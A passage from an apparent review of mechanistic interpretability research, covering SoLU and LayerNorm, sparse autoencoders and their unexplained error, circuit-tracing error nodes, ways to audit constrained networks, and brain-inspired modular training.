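One author checked this more carefully on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. He knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, and the team calls the experiment informal, but they believe the effect is real because it was so striking.

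The algebra proves that LayerNorm can restore suppressed features, though a trained network might make little use of this. The recovery in performance suggests that the networks did use it, because they performed worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could rescale them. But LayerNorm often makes training easier for other reasons, which is why the team added it. The "left/right" check is the most direct evidence, but it covers only one neuron. Elhage and colleagues call the case for superposition circumstantial.

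One test would be to set the weak activations to zero before the LayerNorm and measure how much the loss rises. Another would be to train models whose LayerNorm divides by a fixed number, so that it could no longer enlarge a weak vector. If performance fell back towards that of SoLU alone, rescaling would probably explain the recovery.

SoLU therefore probably moves complexity out of sight rather than removing it, though this is unproven. The spread-out features may use the same neurons as before, at activation levels too low for an inspector to notice. Nobody has shown that the SoLU networks are more complicated overall than the ordinary ones. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe that they understood all the features.

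Barez and colleagues conclude from this episode that local constraints may not remove a network's incentive to use superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

### The case that SoLU was still a gain

Elhage and colleagues still regard SoLU as an improvement, because it let them understand many features they couldn't before. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models despite considerable effort. In the same layer of SoLU models, they found neurons that respond to the final piece of a word split into several tokens, and separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the middle layers, one neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. Some neurons near the output help spell out a word. For example, one responds to the token "st" and makes "rag" more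 likely, as in "stragglers".

In the one-layer model, the researchers could also check a neuron's label against its effect on the output. Apart from LayerNorm, a neuron there affects the output only by raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens, which researchers can calculate from the weights. A neuron that responds to Base64 text raises the scores of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowers those of common English words. This shows that the neuron does something sensible when strongly active, but it doesn't rule out other features at weaker levels.

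This defence is reasonable if the goal is to learn what kinds of features networks have, but much weaker if the goal is to certify that a network contains no dangerous procedure, because the features that remain hidden might be part of one.

### Monosemantic networks at no extra loss

Some polysemanticity may disappear without moving elsewhere in the network. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on artificial data with known features. They randomly compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the original features. Each feature was present in one of every 64 inputs, so the average input contained eight. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its strongest response to a single feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features.

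Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. With small steps, many neurons responded to most of the features. With the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which filter out interference by keeping a neuron silent unless its input is strong enough to suggest that its feature is present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, which silenced every neuron, and let them shrink slowly towards zero until the neurons began to respond. They switched the shrinking off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with comparable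 loss.

The monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, and better with more than 512, the number of features. Extra neurons require more computation, and when the researchers randomly removed connections to reduce it, the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. Monosemantic neurons also became scarcer as inputs contained more features, and almost none remained when a typical input contained about 128, twice the number of dimensions. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative biases were enough only if they also shrank slowly. The researchers also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

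Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about one per input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together, these neurons add a small amount to each output in proportion to the strength of its feature. This makes the outputs more accurate because a faint signal could be either interference or a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. There is only about one such neuron per dimension because a linear correction can't use more.

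In this experiment, the constraint left some computation in polysemantic form, but the researchers found it and could say what it did. They didn't understand the algorithm used by the polysemantic networks, however. The experiment suggests that a network can be hard to read simply because training happened to reach that solution, even though an equally good, readable one existed. But the features were artificial, and the loss was squared error, a choice that matters a great deal.

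### One active neuron, several features

Researchers at Anthropic later stopped trying to design networks without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes several attempts to train networks with sparse activations, including some that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in those networks because no two neurons can combine to represent anything, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

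Their explanation uses a network with one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to A and B, the network always has two tokens to choose between, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

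The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. In this example, a neuron reduces the loss by the amount of information its on-or-off state carries, which is greatest when it is on half the time. A neuron reserved for a feature that appears once in a thousand tokens would reduce the loss by only about 0.008, compared with 0.69 for a neuron that divides the inputs evenly. Reserving a neuron for a single feature can still give the lower loss if that feature is very common. If A were present half the time and the other three a sixth of the time each, reserving the neuron for A would give a loss of 0.55, while sharing it with B would give 0.61.

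This example uses cross-entropy, the loss language models train on. Bricken and colleagues point out that the two kinds of solution may have the same loss under squared error, and in this example they do. If the loss is the squared distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the dedicated neuron and the shared one both have an average loss of exactly 0.5. This is consistent with what Jermyn and colleagues found, and it is a reason to doubt that their method would transfer to language models.

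This problem is separate from relocation. Even when a constraint holds perfectly and no computation moves to LayerNorm or another layer, neurons can be hard to read because each represents a group of features. Some groups might be natural categories, such as "A or B" when both are kinds of punctuation, but the loss in the example doesn't depend on whether the grouping makes sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, trained with squared error on the activations of an ordinary model.

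In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), each unit of the MLP layer computes either "P and Q" or "P and not Q". The rule is easy to read, but P and Q are usually polysemantic directions spread over many coordinates. Only a small subset of the units is directly readable.

### SoLU in vision networks

How much performance a network loses under a SoLU constraint also depends on the rest of its design. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to small image classifiers. They placed it at the end of each block, just before the block adds its result to the residual stream. These blocks are bottlenecks, which expand or reduce the number of channels, the image network's equivalent of vector coordinates. The researchers tried three designs with two kinds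 of normalisation inside the block. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using statistics from many images, while layer normalisation rescales each image by itself.

| Block design | Accuracy lost with SoLU, batch normalisation | Accuracy lost with SoLU, layer normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted bottleneck | nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-like | 6% | 1% |

In the SoLU language models, an extra LayerNorm restored nearly all the lost performance. In the networks Hollard and colleagues tested, the same combination of SoLU and LayerNorm ruined the performance of some and barely affected others. They interpret a large loss as a sign that a design depends on interference between features, and they recommend designs that depend on it less.

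Their measurements don't fit this reading well. In one of the worst-affected designs, the channels overlapped little before the change and more after it, although SoLU is meant to reduce overlap. Its placement may be part of the reason. The language models applied SoLU to the MLP's hidden neurons, whereas here it acts on the block's output, where it can suppress the signal the block passes on. The experiments measured accuracy and overlap, so they don't show whether any channel became easier to interpret.

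### Ordinary neurons as a sparse basis

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of the original case for special activation functions, that ordinary neurons are a poor unit of analysis. The researchers compared how many neurons and how many sparse autoencoder features it takes to account for one behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta.

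The behaviour was subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verb forms' scores and kept the top contributors as the circuit. They then replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. A circuit scored well if the model still preferred the right verb as strongly, and if removing the circuit instead destroyed that preference.

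About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, about as few as the sparse autoencoder needed. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position in the text. The result also held in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders, partly because many researchers measured the MLP layer's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before W₂, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately, and this alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

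Individual neurons could also control behaviour. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

A constraint meant to produce small circuits therefore needs to produce smaller ones than ordinary neurons do when measured in the right place, and it is not known whether SoLU does. Arora and colleagues suggest that changes made for performance may already have made MLP layers sparser. Llama uses gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, and this may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. The ordinary models in the SoLU study had an older design similar to GPT-3's, so the 35% figure may not apply to current models.

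A small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to label. For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One neuron in an agreement circuit responds positively at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

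## Measuring what an interpretation leaves unexplained

Labelling the strong activations of a SoLU neuron explains part of what the layer does, but a researcher also needs to know how much is left. The unexplained remainder, also called dark matter, is the part of a network's activations or performance that an interpretation doesn't account for. Researchers measure it in several ways, and an interpretation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Sparse autoencoders are a good place to start because their remainder is a vector that anyone can compute.

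### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and turns it into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero. It then rebuilds x from the list:

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and σ is an activation function. Each column of D is a direction, and each number in z is the strength of one direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the number of directions is the autoencoder's width.

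Training uses activations recorded from the network and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

where S is a penalty that keeps z sparse. Older designs penalise the sum of the absolute values in z. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest numbers and need no penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders set every number below a learned threshold to zero and penalise how many remain.

Without a sparsity constraint, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly by using two units for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. This would explain nothing, since the units would be as hard to interpret as the original coordinates. With the constraint, the reconstruction loses some of x. An input may contain more features than z can represent at once, or a feature that has no direction in the dictionary. Some features may not correspond to single directions.

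The penalty can also cause errors. Suppose a feature is present with strength 2 and the penalty is 0.4 times its activation z. The autoencoder then minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 1.8. TopK and JumpReLU reduce this shrinkage but don't eliminate it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstructions of one widely used set of JumpReLU autoencoders were still about 10% shorter than the original vectors.

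The remainder is r = x − x̂.

### Variance and loss can disagree

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0.1 means the interpretation explains 90% of the variance. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that direction.

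Suppose a layer carries two independent features. Feature A has a variance of 100, but the later layers ignore it. Feature B is +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural. Both cases are equally common, so its variance is 1. The next word is either "is" or "are", and the network computes a score for "is" minus a score for "are" equal to 4B. It therefore gives the right verb a probability of 0.982, so its loss is 0.018.

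| Interpretation | Variance explained | Loss after substitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captures A and B | 100% | 0.018 |
| Captures A, replaces B with its average | 99% | 0.693 |
| Captures B, replaces A with its average | 1% | 0.018 |

The second interpretation explains 99% of the variance, but the network that uses it can only guess the verb. The third explains almost none but preserves the behaviour completely.

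The loss in the last column comes from a substitution test. The researcher inserts x̂ in place of x, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures the loss. Researchers often report the result as a fraction:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

The fraction of loss recovered is (L₀ − L̂)/(L₀ − L), where L is the network's normal loss, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ is the loss with the layer's activations removed. This fraction can make an interpretation look better than it is, because removing a whole layer's activations may damage the network so badly that L₀ is very high. If L is 2.0, L₀ is 10 and L̂ is 2.4, the interpretation recovers 95% of the loss. But the loss has still risen by 0.4, about forty times the typical difference between a SoLU model and its ordinary counterpart. Reporting the increase itself is therefore safer.

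An average can also hide damage to a rare behaviour. If a procedure matters on one token in a thousand, and omitting it raises the loss there by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002.

The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does, even when its direction wasn't chosen to cause harm. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee (2024) in which autoencoder errors raised a model's loss more than random errors of the same length. Later experiments replaced the random errors with steps in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. This is probably because networks tolerate errors in directions their activations seldom take, so random errors do unusually little damage for their size.

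### Deleting the remainder

Another test deletes the remainder and leaves the explained part exactly as the network computed it:

damage = loss with x − r inserted − loss with x

For a sparse autoencoder in one layer, deleting the remainder is the same as substitution, since x − r is x̂. The tests differ when the interpretation is a description in words. If a researcher labels a neuron "phrases relating to music", deleting the remainder means setting the neuron to zero on all text unrelated to music. Substitution also replaces its activations on musical text with the values predicted from the label, such as a constant 3. Substitution therefore measures the performance lost by mispredicting how strongly the neuron responds to music, as well as the performance lost by removing its responses to other text.

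Neither test detects redundancy well. If two attention heads each supply the same fact, deleting one may not change the loss, even though the network normally uses both. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Circuit Tracing* that a mechanism that works alongside others may be important to identify even if the network could do without it.

### Interpretability over the full range of activations

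The SoLU neuron study covered only strong activations. A better test samples a unit's activations at every level, for example by sorting them into ten equal groups (deciles) from weakest to strongest. For each decile, we compute the fraction of examples that the unit's label correctly identifies as active, and the average of these ten fractions measures the label over the whole range. We separately compute the fraction of inactive examples that the label correctly rejects. Suppose a label identifies every example in the top decile, then 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the next five and 10% in each of the last four. Its average would be 43%, but it would look perfect to someone who saw only the strongest examples.

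Engels and colleagues automated a test of this kind. A language model wrote an explanation from the examples that activated a unit most strongly, then used only that explanation to predict whether the unit would be active on other text. For each unit, they used seven examples from each activation decile and 50 examples on which it was inactive.

A good score still doesn't show that the network uses the unit, and the test ignores everything in the remainder. The score also means little unless researchers compare it with that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same network with its directions kept close to their random starting points. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that such autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

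### What the autoencoder's error contains

Gao and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder's error seems to level off above zero as its width increases, even though a wider autoencoder has room for more features. Engels and colleagues took this work as their starting point and studied the error itself, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They recorded about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map M that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The map splits the error in two:

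linear error = Mx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Mx

They fitted M on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. A feature missing from the dictionary would contribute to the linear error. If the dictionary has no direction for "this text is about chess", the error on chess texts contains that direction, and a linear map can compute its strength from x. An error that depends on which other features are present is harder to predict with a linear map.

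The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and about half is a fair summary. A linear readout of x predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Small and larger autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

As the autoencoders grew wider, the linear part shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active directions per token was fixed. For example, an autoencoder might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable, and a wider one might leave 14%, of which 30% is predictable. The nonlinear part is about 10% of the total variance in both cases. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width. It also fell when the autoencoders could use more directions per token.

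Engels and colleagues extrapolate from the middle layers and estimate that some linear error would also remain at very large widths. The estimate depends on the trends continuing beyond the sizes they tested.

They then checked whether the nonlinear error was just a collection of features that the autoencoder hadn't learned yet. They took one autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its units were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but like the poor predictability of the nonlinear error's length, they suggest that this error isn't just unlearned features. Curved features, which don't lie along a single direction, could be one source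 of it.

Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the error's size, so this error isn't harmless noise. Adding back the linear error had a similar effect, perhaps slightly larger for its size.

Some of the error might come from the autoencoder rather than the network. A better procedure for choosing which directions to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Autoencoders on the preceding attention and MLP layers could predict up to about 10% of the total error, leaving most of it unexplained.

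A single autoencoder is therefore a poor way to compare a constrained network with an ordinary one. The unexplained remainder from a narrow autoencoder includes many features that a wider one would find, whereas more of the remainder from a wide autoencoder is what this kind of autoencoder struggles to represent. A constraint might reduce the first part of the remainder and increase the second.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

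An autoencoder's remainder comes from a single layer. To follow a computation through many layers, Ameisen and colleagues built a single replacement for all the MLP layers in a model. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024.

The cross-layer transcoder uses sparsely active features to predict the outputs of MLP layers from their inputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

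The 11.5% error accumulates across layers. With all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study one prompt closely, they added back, as a constant, the part of each layer's output that the features missed. They also fixed the attention weights and LayerNorm scaling at their values from the original run. The resulting model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt. The match is guaranteed whatever the features are, so it is no evidence that they are right.

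The researchers then drew a graph of the influences between features, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The constants they had added appear as error nodes. An error node influences other nodes, but it has no inputs and no interpretation, so the influences can't be traced back past it.

*Circuit Tracing* introduced two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the completeness score as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or prompt tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It describes the replacement score as the fraction of the paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

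Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 70% of its input from a word in the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8, or about 0.76.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example graph from the 18-layer model with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37. This is probably because the paths were longer, and each extra step is another chance to meet an error node. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate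 ones. If every step kept 80% or 78% of the influence, respectively, paths of those lengths would keep about 60% and 40%, close to the reported replacement scores.

Making a graph small enough to read leaves more unexplained. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered its completeness to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

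The averages matter less when the errors fall mostly on the inputs an inspector cares about. One test prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

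Some of what the graphs leave out doesn't appear as error. Because the researchers fixed the attention weights, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. When they asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. If a network's computation moved into the choice of attention weights, the network could therefore still get excellent scores.

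Reconstruction error and graph scores can also rank methods differently. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares autoencoders for tracing influences across whole conversation turns. The design with the slightly higher reconstruction error, 0.167 versus 0.162, produced the better-explained graphs.

### Effective features per neuron

The measures so far describe an interpretation's failures. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead use a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much superposition a layer contains. They record the activations of the autoencoder's units over many inputs and calculate each unit's share of the total:

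pᵢ = total activation of unit i / total activation of all units

From these shares they calculate the entropy, which is large when the activation is spread evenly over many units. Its exponential is the number of effective features F, and dividing by the number of neurons N gives ψ:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

ψ = F/N

If four units have equal shares, F is 4, and ψ is 2 for a layer with two neurons. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to 2.56 and ψ to 1.28. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so a ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

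That interpretation is too literal. Four features need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, even if their shares are unequal. If a layer with three neurons stored the four unequal features above, they would have to overlap, but ψ would be 0.85. The measure gives little weight to rare features, which are the most likely to be in superposition. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as a literal count.

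The autoencoder-based estimate tracked superposition in toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Across many levels of sparsity, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the models' weights. The estimate also depended on the settings. It levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder divided single features into ever finer pieces. Comparisons are therefore valid only between networks measured with the same settings.

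A fall in F can mean different things. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, cut the number of effective features by up to half in small networks, and accuracy fell as well. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature had to occupy several neurons to survive, which left room for fewer features. But in a network learning modular addition, F dropped sharply just as the network stopped relying on memorised sums and began to solve new ones. In the terms used for constrained networks, the first case resembles lost capability and the second removal.

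Bereska and colleagues mainly used ψ to test a prediction about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these inputs because an attacker can exploit the interference between features. If so, adversarial training, which includes such inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition.

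In the experiments on image classifiers, adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some networks and reduced it in others. The number as much as doubled when a network only had to distinguish two classes, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks with spare capacity use more features for defense, and networks without spare capacity use fewer features. They did not establish whether the changes in superposition caused the changes in robustness, and they list several patterns they couldn't explain.

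In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the effect of adversarial training also depended on the layer. It reduced the number of effective features by up to 50% in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the late ones. A researcher who measured only the early layers would have reported a simpler network. These results don't prove that complexity moved from the early layers to the late ones, because the new late features may compute things that the original network never did.

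### Auditing a constrained network

An audit could apply these tools to an ordinary network and a constrained one with the same loss. The auditor would train sparse autoencoders at the same places in both networks, including the MLP neurons, the attention outputs and the residual stream after every block. Both sets of autoencoders need the same data, relative width and number of active directions. The auditor should also try several widths, in case a single width favors one of the networks.

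The auditor would then insert the reconstructions, first one place at a time and then everywhere at once, and record the rise in loss overall and on separate tasks. Inserting them all at once matters because small errors accumulate, as they did in the 18-layer model. The auditor would also score the units' labels over all ten deciles, with barely trained autoencoders as a control. Finally, the auditor would compare ψ and the linear and nonlinear errors at each place.

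Suppose the results for the rise in loss are as follows.

| Reconstructions inserted in | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP layers | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.20 | 0.23 |

If the constraint applies only to the MLP layers, an auditor who checks only those layers will report a fivefold improvement, even though the network as a whole has become slightly harder to explain. In the extreme case, a constraint could push all the useful computation out of the MLP layers. Whatever remained unexplained in those layers would then have no effect on the network's performance, because the layers would contribute nothing.

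How much an interpretation appears to miss also depends on where in the network we measure. In the four-neuron SoLU example, a feature on one neuron has a squared length of 14.4 after SoLU, and a feature spread over two neurons has one of 0.27. If the two occur equally often and an interpretation ignores the second, it misses about 2% of the total squared length. After LayerNorm both features have the same length, so the same interpretation misses half of the total. An auditor should measure the vector that the next layer receives.

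Even a complete set of autoencoders does not capture how attention weights are computed, so a good result would not rule out that complexity has moved there. Sparse autoencoders may also give better results for networks trained to have sparse activations, because they are designed to find that structure. This is a reason to rely more on the loss and on interventions than on variance explained.

None of these studies makes the comparison. Engels and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues examined ordinary language models. Bereska and colleagues measured one layer at a time, which they warn may miss features spread across layers through the residual stream or attention. They propose limiting superposition with an architecture such as SoLU, then testing whether the network becomes harder to fool. That experiment would show whether superposition causes vulnerability, but not where the displaced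 features went.

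## Locality penalties: networks that look simple and networks that can be understood

A locality penalty applies to the connections between neurons, whereas SoLU applies to their activations. The penalty discourages long connections, so neurons that work together end up side by side. Researchers can then draw the trained network and look for separate clusters. Even if the clusters are clear, researchers may not be able to tell what the network computes.

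### How brain-inspired modular training works

The order of neurons in an ordinary MLP layer is arbitrary, because moving a neuron along with its weights does not change the network's output. Position matters in brains because longer nerve fibres take up more space and use more energy. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which similarly penalizes longer connections more heavily during training.

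Each neuron gets a position on a plane, with each layer in its own row. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus a fixed gap y between rows. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

where the sums run over all weights w and biases b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the gap between rows is 0.1. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.15 if its neurons are 0.2 apart sideways, and 1.0 if they are 1.9 apart. Without the sideways distance, the formula would be an ordinary L1 penalty, which shrinks weights regardless of where they are.

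Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons far apart. Every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and, for each one, makes the swap within the layer that most shortens the connections. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so a swap makes the drawing of the network tidier without changing its function or simplifying its computation. Swaps can still affect later training, because they lower the penalty on some weights.

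| Task | Ordinary network | With BIMT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula with independent parts (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared parts (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Nested formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| In-context regression (loss) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Separating two interlocking crescents (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
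| MNIST handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

These drops in accuracy are small in absolute terms. The loss on the nested formula rose about elevenfold, but the typical error grew only from about 0.01 to 0.04, on outputs between 0 and 2.8. On MNIST, the network made a third more errors. Because the loss rose, some of the simplification may come from a slightly worse approximation.

### Visual simplicity and legibility

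A network is visually simple if a drawing of it shows few connections. It is legible if a person can state what it computes and use that statement to predict its behaviour, including on new inputs and after someone removes a part. Legibility is close to what Lipton (2016) called simulatability, the ease with which a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation.

The networks that learned formulas have both properties. One had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and its drawing split into two halves, each connected only to the inputs it needed. Another had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and the only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the sum under the root. Liu and colleagues could also read off how the first network squares a number:

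x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

Here σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the activation function. The formula predicts both the network's successes and its errors. It gives 0.98 for x = 1 but only 0.83 for x = −1, although the correct answer is 1 in both cases.

The network trained on modular addition is harder to read. It receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. After training, the drawing looked like a tree with three separate branches. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie. The network needed all three branches to add accurately, though someone who saw only the drawing might take each one for a complete circuit. When the researchers removed one branch, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the branch. Guessing would give 1.7%.

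Two of the three branches together usually gave the wrong answer, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' comparison of the branches to voters whose majority corrects individual errors. If each voter were usually right, two of them would normally agree on the right answer without the third.

Earlier work suggests how branches could depend on one another. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary networks use trigonometric identities to do modular addition. Suppose each branch scores a candidate answer by cos(2πkd/59), where d is the candidate's distance from the correct answer and k is a whole number that differs between branches. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a tiny error could change the result. If a second branch with k = 8 adds its scores, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1.68, so the correct answer stands out clearly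 only when the branches are combined. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their branches work this way.

Whatever the mechanism, the branches come together at the output, where their scores add up and the softmax compares them. The penalty doesn't act on that comparison, and a drawing of the weights doesn't show it. This isn't evidence that the penalty moved complexity there, since an ordinary network may combine its scores the same way.

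The permutation task had a similar problem. The network had to combine two permutations (reorderings) of four objects, and only nine embedding neurons remained active. That number matches the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrices used to represent these permutations. One neuron was easy to interpret, with a value of 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. But when the researchers tried to derive all nine neurons from the matrices with a linear map, the best fit left 56% of the squared size unexplained. They suspect that the network combines several representations.

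In the regression task, a two-layer transformer sees one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and has to work out w to predict wx for a new x. The drawing showed which neurons were active, but no single neuron determined w. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) had found that networks trained on in-context regression encode w linearly, which would make it easier to read. The penalty may have produced a sparser but less legible code, but the experiment didn't include a matching analysis of an ordinary network.

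Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from this transformer because it works against sparsity. Removing it also rules out the kind of rescaling that may have hidden features in SoLU models. Doing without LayerNorm would be harder in large models, which rely on normalisation for stable training.

### Weights too faint to see

The drawings include every weight. They look sparse because each line's thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer, and people can't see very thin lines. Together, those faint connections could matter. A thousand inputs with weights of 0.01 contribute as much as ten inputs with weights of 1 if they all push in the same direction. If their signs are random, they contribute about 0.3.

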